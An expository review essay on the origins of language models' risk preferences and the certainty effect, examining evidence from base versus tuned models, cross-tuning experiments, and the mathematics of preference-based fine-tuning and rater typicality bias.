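The case that models copy their reasons from human text comes mainly from Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025). Payne points out that everyday language contains rules for risk, such as "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" for people who are ahead and "desperate times call for desperate measures" for people who are behind. He wrote new scenarios, each with a safe, a medium and a risky option of equal expected value, and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude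 Sonnet 4. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the safe tactic 89% of the time when the score was level and the riskiest one 86% of the time when their team was behind. The pattern reversed in a story about a career change, with the models choosing the safe option 87% of the time when the story presented a threat and 42% of the time when it presented an opportunity. When Payne removed the story and gave two of the models only the numbers, the difference between gains and losses disappeared.

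The scenarios were new, so the models could not have recalled answers word for word, and their choices depended on the story, as they would if the models had copied reasons from human text. But the championship result may show less bias than it seems to. The losing team was 15 points down with two minutes left, and a coach in that position has good reason to try something drastic, because a safe tactic would still lose the game. The options also had equal expected value, so the results don't show whether a story could outweigh a difference in expected value.

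Copied advice would make models cautious about losses as well as gains. This fits the unprompted choices of gpt-oss-120B and those of GPT-4, which took a sure loss of $3,000 when 92% of people had gambled. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also found GPT-4 to be risk averse over losses. A direct test would present the same gamble to a model as a prediction ("What do most people choose?") and as a request for advice ("What should my sister do?"). If the caution comes from advice, it should be stronger when the model is asked for advice. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran something like the prediction test. It asked ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini to simulate particular survey respondents, and both were more risk averse than the people they were simulating. The models may have given advice instead of predicting, or they may have turned a cautious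 majority into a near-unanimous one. However, all of these models had further training after pretraining, and only a base model could show that the advice came from the original text.

### Following the preference back to its source

Results from base models give little support to the idea that language models learn to favour guarantees by imitating human text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured the certainty effect in two base models, using the same kind of bias score as in the table above. T5 (11 billion parameters) scored 0.09 and OLMo (7 billion) scored 0.00, whereas a model that matched the 1979 respondents exactly would score 0.45 on their pair of questions. OLMo may have scored zero because it answered at random, which would give the smaller prize the same share in both questions, but in that case text prediction had still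 not taught it the human preference in a usable form. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky also swapped the fine-tuning data of two models and concluded that pretraining shapes a model's biases more than fine-tuning does, but any certainty effect that pretraining left in the base models was weak or hidden.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared up to 120 base models with their fine-tuned counterparts as predictors of human choices. For each decision, they correlated the probability a model gave to each option with what people did. In repeated games such as bargaining, where people retaliate and build reputations, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, the fine-tuned model predicted better in 62 of 90. If models learned human attitudes to gambles from raw text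 and later training distorted them, the base models should have predicted the lottery choices better. However, correlation ignores a constant shift, so a fine-tuned model that was 20 percentage points too cautious on every lottery would score as well as an accurate one.

Tracing an answer to a particular document is harder still. Vo and colleagues searched Olmo's instruction-tuning data for examples that could explain 1,590 biased answers, and found a few clear matches. For instance, when asked for a random number, the base model most often gave 1 and the instruction-tuned model 42, and the data contained a request for a random number with the reply 42. Such matches were rare, and the researchers suspect that most biases come from patterns spread over many examples. They also asked each question in 30 different everyday settings. The more stable an answer was across these settings, the more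 often it was already the base model's most common answer, rising from 21% of cases for the least stable answers to 62% for the most stable. This suggests that the stable answers come from pretraining, but the researchers didn't search the pretraining text.

Statistical methods can estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, and could in principle find the passages behind a preference for the sure $3,000. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single method may give an incomplete picture, and someone could pick the method whose result suits them.

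Another approach is to control the training data completely. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, used the same kind of loss as any language model to train a very small model on only a million equations, with no text about risk. The equations resembled expected-value calculations. In one version, their numbers were distributed as they are in life, with probabilities following the frequency of English phrases for likelihood and amounts following debits from British bank accounts. In that version, the model's internal representations placed probabilities near 50% close together and those near 0% and 100% far apart, much like the weights people seem to give them.

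These weights would be enough to produce a certainty effect. On the curve that fits the model best, an 80% chance gets a weight of about 0.58. If every dollar counts equally, an 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth 0.58 × $4,000 = $2,320, less than the sure $3,000. When both probabilities are quartered, the 20% chance of $4,000 gets a weight of 0.26 and is worth about $1,040, while the 25% chance of $3,000 gets 0.29 and is worth about $860. A chooser with these weights would take the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $4,000 in the second, as people did in 1979.

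The arithmetic model never made choices, though. Zhu and colleagues used its internal numbers in a regression fitted to human choices. The regression explained 71% of the variation in one large dataset, compared with 52% for prospect theory, but it had hundreds of numbers to work with and prospect theory has only a few. Training on equations with evenly spread numbers did almost as well, at 69%, but produced less human-like curves. The experiment shows that something like the human weighting of probabilities can arise without any text about choices, but not whether it does so in a large model that has also been trained on such text.

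### Biases that run the other way

Kahneman and Tversky adapted their problem from one by the economist Maurice Allais, and researchers often call the switch between their gambles the Allais pattern. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* gave an Allais problem to text-davinci-003, an early version of GPT-3.5. The model broke the same rule as people do, but in the opposite direction. There are only two ways to break it, so the model must have favoured the riskier gamble when a certain option was available and the safer one when none was.

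Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024) tested GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* and found that it didn't break the rule. It calculated the expected values and chose the chance of $4,000 in both the original and the quartered pair. A model imitating the human majority would have taken the sure sum in the original pair. Yet on Ellsberg's one-urn problem, the same model at the same setting matched the majority, preferring known odds in both questions. Its choice of the gamble also conflicts with the result from Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4, also from June 2023, strongly preferred the sure $3,000. The difference may depend on whether the prompt led the model to calculate first.

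The Wharton researchers found two more reversals. GPT-4 showed the reverse of anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, and GPT-3.5 showed the reverse of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work* concludes that training data is an unlikely source of these reversed biases, because biases copied from people should go in the same direction as human biases.

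This argument refutes only the simplest form of imitation, in which a model's answers follow the percentages in human experiments. The answers could still come from other human text. GPT-4's calculation for the $4,000 gamble, for example, could have come from decision theory textbooks, which contain many like it. The models tested were also all finished models, so a reversal could have entered after pretraining. Researchers observed this in at least one model, OLMo, whose certainty effect went from 0.00 in the base model to −0.13 after fine-tuning, meaning that the fine-tuned model took the smaller prize less often when that prize was guaranteed.

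The Wharton reversals also depend on the questions. Suri and colleagues found both effects in the human direction. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, valued an owned item more than an identical new one. When they asked it to think of a number and then guess how many books a bartender owns, its average guess was 21 after a low number and 106 after a high one. People's averages were 23 and 81. Ten trials with GPT-4 gave averages of 22 and 94. If the direction of a bias can change with the wording, a reversal in one experiment is weak evidence of where the bias came from.

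Recent models pose a more serious problem for the imitation explanation. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that six of seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, gambled in 84% to nearly 100% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value, and in at most 11% when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, they gambled in 14% to 38% of trials. In a 1979 experiment, by contrast, 80% of people turned down a gamble worth $200 more on average than the sure sum. The comparison is loose, because people also accept gambles whose advantage is large enough. Still, these models seem to choose the option with the higher expected value, and to prefer the safe one only when the two are equal. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a Qwen model was almost risk-neutral over gains and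 less loss-averse than people typically are.

The broader claim survives all this partly because it rules out so few results. Human writing includes the views of gamblers, accountants and worried parents, so some passage will match almost any answer. Testing the claim requires measuring the text before anyone looks at the model's choices.

### Language as a source of human heuristics

Psychologists usually attribute the framing and endowment effects to loss aversion, and other mental shortcuts to saving effort. Suri and colleagues found these effects in ChatGPT, which they argue has neither motive. If patterns in language are enough to produce the effects in a model, those patterns might also contribute to the effects in people.

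If a language model favours certainty in ambiguous choices as people do, that tells us less about the cause of the human bias than it first appears. The people who wrote the training text already had this bias, and a model that imitated them well would make similar choices without sharing the cause.

However, Payne cites some independent evidence from people. In the psychologist David Mandel's work on the disease problem, much of the framing effect disappears once the analysis allows for how people read the numbers. Someone may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure option is better in the first description than in the second, so a person whose choice changes with the description has read the words in an ordinary way and chosen sensibly.

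## Instruction tuning: does it create the bias or bring it out?

Base models show little or no certainty effect, while some models fine-tuned from them show a strong one. Fine-tuning could have taught those models to favour guarantees or brought out a tendency they already had. Two studies with three authors in common seem to give opposite answers. *Instructed to Bias* reports that tuning introduces or amplifies biases, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* concludes that pretraining is their main source.

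### Scores before and after tuning

For the 2024 study, Itzhak and colleagues wrote control questions resembling Kahneman and Tversky's quartered pair and treatment questions resembling the original pair, in which the smaller prize is guaranteed. They varied the prizes between $2,400 and $5,000, used several wordings and put the options in both orders, which produced 336 control and 504 treatment questions.

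The bias score compares how often a model takes the smaller prize in each set:

bias score = *T* − *C*,

where *T* is the share of treatment questions in which it takes the smaller prize and *C* is the share of control questions. A model that took the smaller prize whenever it was guaranteed and never otherwise would score 1. For the 1979 respondents, the score is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45.

| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After RLHF as well |
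|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.03 | 0.29 | not tested |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.17 | not tested |

The score rose in all three model families, although the rise in T5 was not statistically significant. The two tuned GPT-3 models are OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 scored well above the human figure, but it always gave its most likely answer, and a perfect imitator of people would also score well above that figure if it did the same.

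### Doubts about the comparison

As with OLMo, the GPT-3 base model's score of zero may only mean that the payoffs didn't affect its answers. In the study's product-choice task, it picked the last option almost every time. If it did the same with the gambles, it would score 0.00 because their order varied.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected answers differently from the tuned and base models. The tuned models wrote out their choices. For the base models, the researchers compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, such as "Option A" and "Option B", and counted the most likely one as the model's choice. They acknowledge that this difference might have influenced the results, but when they applied the probability method to the tuned models in a small test, the scores hardly changed. The more serious worry is that the base models may not have identified what kind of answer the question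 required.

Mistral's base model supports that worry. The researchers first showed it a few unrelated choices, such as whether it would prefer a white or a black shirt, to teach it the format. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that the tuned version had scored without examples. The examples had nothing to do with guaranteed money, so this base model must already have had the tendency. However, the other base models still scored low after seeing such examples, and the tuned Mistral's score also rose when it was shown them.

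Tuning also makes models more likely to repeat a single answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could vary their answers in stated proportions. The answers from tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 were further from those proportions than their base models' answers. This repetition can't explain the higher bias scores by itself, because the 2024 study counted only the most likely answer from both base and tuned models, even when another answer was almost as likely.

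Random errors could explain more of the bias. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that someone who follows expected utility but chooses with some randomness can seem to show the certainty effect. Suppose a chooser's answers follow the temperature formula, with expected utilities as the scores. The control question quarters both probabilities, which also quarters the gap between the two scores. The odds of taking the smaller prize in a treatment question are therefore the fourth power of the odds in the matching control question. If the odds are 2 to 1 in the control question, they are 16 to 1 in the treatment question, so the chooser takes the smaller prize 67% of the time in the control question and 94% in the treatment question. The bias score is then 0.27, even though the chooser gives no extra weight to the guarantee.

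A model that always gives its most likely answer has no randomness of this kind, but small changes in wording and order can have a similar effect. Scores of 0.24 and 0.29 are therefore weak evidence of a certainty effect. Text-davinci-003's score of 0.67 is much stronger evidence. Random errors don't reverse a majority, so they leave both shares on the same side of 50%, where they can differ by at most 0.5. To produce a score of 0.67, most of the model's answers must have switched.

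The cause of that switch is unclear. Itzhak and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.24 to 0.67 to RLHF, but they write that they can't separate its effect from other differences in training that OpenAI didn't disclose. Mistral's developers didn't say which instruction datasets they used. The training of Flan-T5, the tuned T5 model, is well documented, but the rise in the T5 family was not significant.

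### Swapping the instruction data

In the 2025 study, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky addressed the problem of unknown and differing data by swapping two instruction datasets between two base models, OLMo and T5. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had used Flan, which gathers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer.

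The researchers trained each base model on each dataset, a method they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples, for a total of 12 models. They measured 32 biases in each model. One was the certainty effect, and another concerned judging logical arguments. The other 30, including framing, anchoring and loss aversion, came from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark of management decisions.

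Each model's 32 scores can be treated as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. If pretraining shapes biases most, models with the same base should lie close together. If instruction data shapes them most, models tuned on the same data should. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model it is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to models in the same group and *b* is the average distance to models in the other group. The score for the grouping is the average over all models. It is 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and about 0 for groups that overlap completely.

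Grouping by base model gave 0.104, and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, not much above the 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that searched for the best two groups without information about the training also reached 0.104. When Itzhak and colleagues used separate scores for each scenario instead of one score per bias, the results were closer, at 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, and both were statistically significant.

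Pretraining mattered more than instruction data by this measure, but none of the groups was distinct. On average, two models with the same base were about 11% closer together than two with different bases. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was about 4%.

The design may also have favoured pretraining as the explanation. To save computing power, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A model tuned this way may stay closer to its base. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here includes more than their training text. Both objections apply less to a second test of six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Grouping these by base model gave 0.096, compared with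 0.014 for grouping by instruction data.

The results for the certainty effect are much less clear than those for all 32 biases together:

| Base model | Instruction data | Original tuned model | Three cross-tuning runs | Average of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.13 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | Flan | none | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.07 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.17 | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.12 |
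| T5 | Tulu-2 | none | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.07 |

On average, the T5 models scored 0.13 higher than the OLMo models, while the choice of instruction data changed the score by only 0.01. This fits the study's conclusion, but scores also vary widely between seeds. A standard t-test comparing the six T5 runs with the six OLMo runs gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance could explain the gap.

Chance may also explain why tuning lowered OLMo's score from 0.00 to −0.13. Itzhak and colleagues found that result in the original tuned model and chose OLMo partly because of it. When they repeated the tuning on the same data, one run scored 0.16, and the average was zero. A model can also score below zero without disliking guarantees. If it slightly prefers the $4,000 gamble and makes random errors, the temperature formula gives negative scores for the same reason that it gave 0.27 above.

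### Latent and observed bias

Itzhak and colleagues reconcile their two studies by distinguishing latent from observed bias. A latent bias is a pattern that a model acquires in pretraining, whether or not it appears in the answers, and an observed bias is one that does appear. A base model can have a latent certainty effect and still score near zero because it doesn't answer the question properly. Once instruction tuning teaches it to answer, the bias appears. On this account, the 2024 study measured a rise in observed bias, and the 2025 study traced its source to pretraining.

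The two studies are also compatible for a simpler reason. All 12 models had been through instruction tuning, so cross-tuning can show why tuned models differ from one another, but not whether tuning itself creates a bias. If tuning on any instruction data raised every model's certainty score by 0.2, for example, the distances between the models' points would stay the same, and so would the silhouette scores.

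Latent bias is also an assumption of the 2025 study, which never measured it directly. The researchers assumed from the start that pretraining shapes the latent bias and that random seeds affect only the observed one. Without a separate measurement, the idea of a latent bias is hard to refute, because any bias that appears after tuning could have been latent before. Researchers can look for a latent bias in at least three ways. They can show a base model the answer format, as they did with Mistral, tune it on examples unrelated to the bias, or look for traces of the bias in its internal activations.

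### Looking for a latent bias

Nobody appears to have repeated either study's test of the certainty effect on base and tuned models from 2026. But researchers have used all three approaches to study a different behaviour, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B."

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that the usual comparison of base and tuned models can be misleading. When they wrote the questions in the chat format that tuned models learn, four of six base models answered almost none correctly. Those models had few correct answers to abandon, so tuning seemed to make models more suggestible. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, tuning significantly reduced suggestibility in four of the six families. The 2024 study of the certainty effect may have had a similar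 problem, because it used a chat format for the tuned Mistral but not for its base model.

Gupta and colleagues then tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, the tuned model followed hints at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Much of this behaviour depended on eight attention heads, parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. Resetting those heads to their state without the hint restored 54% to 73% of the correct answers that the model had dropped after seeing the hint, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

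Even without tuning, placing eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before the question raised the rate in the base model from 22% to 69%. In a related test, the same texts had no such effect without speaker labels. The chat format brought out a habit the model already had. However, this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, which a choice between gambles doesn't have. Gupta and colleagues also found that later training can change the strength of such a habit. In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints had more effect after the final stage of reinforcement learning than before it.

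Internal activations give less support to the idea of a latent bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) fed a base model prompts on which its tuned version had either followed a hint or resisted it. If the bias were latent, the base model's activations should predict which hints the tuned model followed. They predicted this most clearly when the user had suggested an answer. For five other kinds of hint, they were hardly better predictors than the content of the question, so some biases that appear after tuning leave no clear trace in the base model.

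Instruction tuning may preserve some biases and create others. Vo and colleagues divided Olmo 3's favourite answers to open questions into those that stayed the same when the setting changed and those that didn't. Stable favourites appeared in 9.8% of questions for the base model and 10.8% after instruction tuning, while favourites that depended on the setting rose from 8.0% to 25.0%. GPT-4's preference for the sure $3,000 seems to be of the second kind, since it disappeared when the gamble was presented as a way to expand a business. If the comparison holds, tuning may have contributed a good deal to that preference.

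### Are tuned models more human, or more cautious?

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's responses, using transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Instruction-tuned models did slightly worse than base models, by 0.11 standard deviations on average. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. If instruction tuning mainly brought out human tendencies, the tuned models should have done better. Each transcript covered a whole session, so a base model could learn the answer format from a participant's earlier responses, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2024 comparison.

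Choices between lotteries may be an exception. Shapira and colleagues found that tuned models usually predicted these choices better than base models. They read both models' answers from token probabilities, so a difference in scoring method can't explain the result. But better prediction doesn't indicate a stronger certainty effect, because a tuned model could predict better by comparing the payoffs more accurately, without giving guarantees any extra weight.

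Wang, Li and Chen (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They gave base and tuned models a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and larger but less likely prizes, up to a 5% chance of $100,000. Both models became a little more cautious after tuning. Llama 3.1's score fell from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen2.5's fell from 26.9 to 22.7, but all four scores stayed in the survey's "average" range. Random answers would also land near the middle of the scale, so the base models' scores may not reflect any attitude to risk.

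Tuning changed the consistency of the models' choices more than their caution. Wang and colleagues also gave the models pairs of lotteries and looked for the utility function that best predicted each model's choices. The best function predicted 70% of choices for the base Llama 3.1 and 94% for the tuned version. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 75% and 83%. The tuned models also responded more strongly to instructions about risk. The difference in Llama 3.1's survey score between prompts that asked for caution and prompts that asked for boldness grew from about 10 points before tuning to 27 after.

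This suggests another reason why certainty scores rise. A base model's answers may depend so much on wording and position that the payoffs hardly affect them. Once tuning makes the answers depend on the payoffs and the story, they can show a certainty effect, steady caution, or a preference for the higher expected value. Which of these appears would depend on the base model and the rest of its training.

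The type of later training seems to matter. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles, each presented in several ways. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the higher expected value, while conversational models were more sensitive to the order and wording of the options. Other parts of training appeared to have little effect. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* also compares matched base and tuned models, but on the St. Petersburg game, a lottery with infinite expected value.

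### What cross-tuning left out

Flan and Tulu-2 are general-purpose datasets that weren't designed to change a model's attitude to risk. Data designed for that purpose can change it precisely. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* fine-tuned an already instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) towards a chosen degree of risk aversion. When the target was 0.0045 on the paper's scale, the model's choices between new investments implied 0.00456. When the target was 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, they implied 0.000087. Pretraining may explain much of the difference between models tuned on ordinary data, but targeted tuning can still change their attitude to risk.

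Cross-tuning also left out preference-based fine-tuning, as the 12 models learned only from example replies. Human feedback could still have influenced them indirectly, especially in the second test with Llama 2 and Mistral, because one of its two datasets, ShareGPT, consists of conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. But the study didn't test the direct effect of such feedback, so its conclusion about pretraining doesn't rule out that human feedback may also contribute to the bias.

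Training on preference data can create a bias even when instruction tuning has not. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed a preference for harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. In plain text, the preference stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning, then jumped when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages without developing the preference, but its pairs compared the quality of reasoning rather than chat replies. The effect of this stage seems to depend on what the better replies have in common.

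## Human raters who favour familiar answers

In preference-based fine-tuning, a model learns the features shared by the replies that raters pick, and familiarity may be one of them. If raters tend to pick the more conventional of two equally good replies, training will make conventional answers more frequent, and "take the $3,000" may be the conventional answer. The mathematics of this stage shows how large this effect could be and which results it could not produce.

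### From choices to rewards

Most preference-based fine-tuning relies on a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply *y* a score *r*(*y*), its reward. The probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B is then

*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

The odds that a rater picks A over B are exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), so only the difference between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, raters split 50/50. If A scores 0.41 more than B, the odds are exp(0.41), or about 1.5 to 1, so 60% of raters pick A.

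Suppose a user asks whether to take $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. Reply A recommends the sure money and reply B recommends the gamble. Developers collect raters' choices between many pairs of replies and train the reward model to lower the average of −ln *P*(chosen over rejected). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that with unlimited comparisons this loss is lowest when the reward model's probabilities match the true proportions of raters who prefer each reply. If 60% of raters prefer A, an ideal reward model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred to B, just as an ideal text predictor matches the proportions in its training text.

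Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that the Bradley-Terry model treats each choice as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality. If raters also respond to something other than quality, the reward model learns that too.

### What the training objective rewards

A language model trained only to raise its average reward would always give the highest-scoring reply, even if just 51% of raters preferred it. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given request, training looks for the probabilities π(*y*) that maximise

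Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability for the reply. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the trained model still matches the starting one, and it grows as they move apart. The weight β sets the price of moving.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. It adds a term with a multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

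*r*(*y*) − β(ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for ln π(*y*) gives ln π₀(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant that is the same for every reply. Taking exponentials,

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum.

With two replies, *Z* cancels. If the reward model reproduces the raters' split, the result is simply

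final odds of A = starting odds of A × (raters' odds of A)^(1/β).

### When familiarity breaks the tie

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They base this on older findings in psychology: people come to like things they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. As a measure of familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives to the text. The reward becomes

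*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α ln π₀(*y*),

where *q* is the reply's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels.) Substituting this into the optimum gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*q*(*y*)/β).

When all the candidate replies are equally good, the second factor is the same for each and cancels out. The trained model's probabilities are then the starting model's, raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model recommends the sure sum 70% of the time and the gamble 30%, and α/β is 2. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.343 and 0.027, which rescale to about 93% and 7%. Lowering the starting model's temperature to one third would have the same effect, but training builds the change into the model.

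Such ties should be common in subjective tasks, but in arithmetic a correct answer can be so much better than a wrong one that familiarity hardly matters.

Typicality bias strengthens whichever answer the starting model already favours. With a power of 3, a model that recommended the gamble 70% of the time would end up recommending it 93% of the time, and one that was evenly divided would stay that way. If a model imitated the 1979 respondents perfectly, it would take the smaller prize 80% of the time when that prize was certain and 35% of the time when both probabilities were quartered. The same power would change those shares to 98% and 14%, raising the model's bias score from 0.45 to 0.85. Typicality bias could therefore greatly enlarge a certainty effect, but the base models that Itzhak and colleagues tested showed little or no such effect.

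Typicality bias also cannot easily explain the jump in their GPT-3 results, from 0.24 after instruction tuning to 0.67 after RLHF. They counted only each model's most likely answer, and raising two probabilities to the same power never changes which is larger. If the answers were equally good, typicality bias should not have changed the score.

Typicality bias can still reverse the starting model's preference, because the formula applies to whole replies and many differently worded replies can recommend the same option. Suppose 40% of the starting model's replies recommend the sure sum, all in one stock phrase, while 60% recommend the gamble in six equally likely wordings. With a power of 3, the stock phrase gets a weight of 0.4³ = 0.064, and the six others together get 6 × 0.1³ = 0.006. After rescaling, about 91% of replies recommend the sure sum. Cautious advice may well be more formulaic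 than bold advice, in which case typicality bias would push models towards caution, but that is only a guess. The effect would also be smaller for replies such as a bare "Option A", which leave little room for different wordings.

### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each reply's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then used a Bradley-Terry regression to measure how well the difference in log-probability predicted which reply was rated more helpful.

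The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. Raters were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer a reply when the difference in typicality rose from one standard deviation below its average to one above. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

The association is clear, but the estimates must be converted before they can be used in the formula. The regression used the average log-probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the *whole reply*. For a reply of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of 0.0057. With β = 0.1, the power is 1.06, and a 70/30 split becomes about 71/29. Using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7 and a split of 99.7 to 0.3. A one-word answer could show this larger effect, but only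 if raters respond to one-word answers as they do to full replies. The α/β of 2 in the worked example is an illustration, and nobody has measured this ratio for advice about gambles.

Equally correct replies can also differ in quality. A clearly written reply may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, and the regression would count the raters' preference for it as typicality bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when trying to produce pairs of short stories that differed only in predictability. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and they had picked half of them as extreme cases.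 Still, raters who prefer predictable text may often prefer it because it is more coherent.

As a second check, *Verbalized Sampling* tests whether five base models assign higher probability to the preferred reply in each pair from four preference datasets. They did so in 52% to 62% of pairs. This comparison did not control for the quality of the replies, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4, not people.

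### Narrowing before and after the ratings

Raters' taste for the familiar may not be the main reason why models repeat themselves, because much of the narrowing can come before preference tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each training stage write short stories, then measured how surprising the stories were, per token, to the other family's base model. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on example replies, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising than its base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. After preference tuning, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%. By this measure, all of the narrowing came before preference tuning. Preference tuning did have an effect by another measure, since it made the stories even less surprising to each family's final model. Olmo 3's favourite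 answers to open questions also became more common at both stages, with the larger rise during instruction tuning.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also had models from every stage of training judge pairs of stories, to test whether training makes a model prefer predictable writing. When they asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point above the base model's. For the pairs that differed most, the upper bound on the increase was about 5 points. The judges were models, so this isn't direct evidence about human raters, but it is evidence against the idea that this training passes on a strong general preference for predictable text.

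Narrowing is not inevitable, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the rate at which two answers from a model match by the rate at which two answers from people match. On survey questions, three of the four instruction-tuned models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their answers were less varied than people's. On programming tasks, where the study measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Further training on enough human answers moved the ratio towards 1 in both cases. The same approach might bring a model's choices between gambles close to the human split. Skobelev and colleagues note that more ratings would not have this effect, because the distortion comes from the training objective. The formula for that objective's optimum does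 not include the number of ratings.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy for repetitive answers requires no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. A model that always gives its most likely reply will then give its most likely list, which contains different jokes. They argue that also asking for probabilities lets the list approximate the range of answers that the base model learned.

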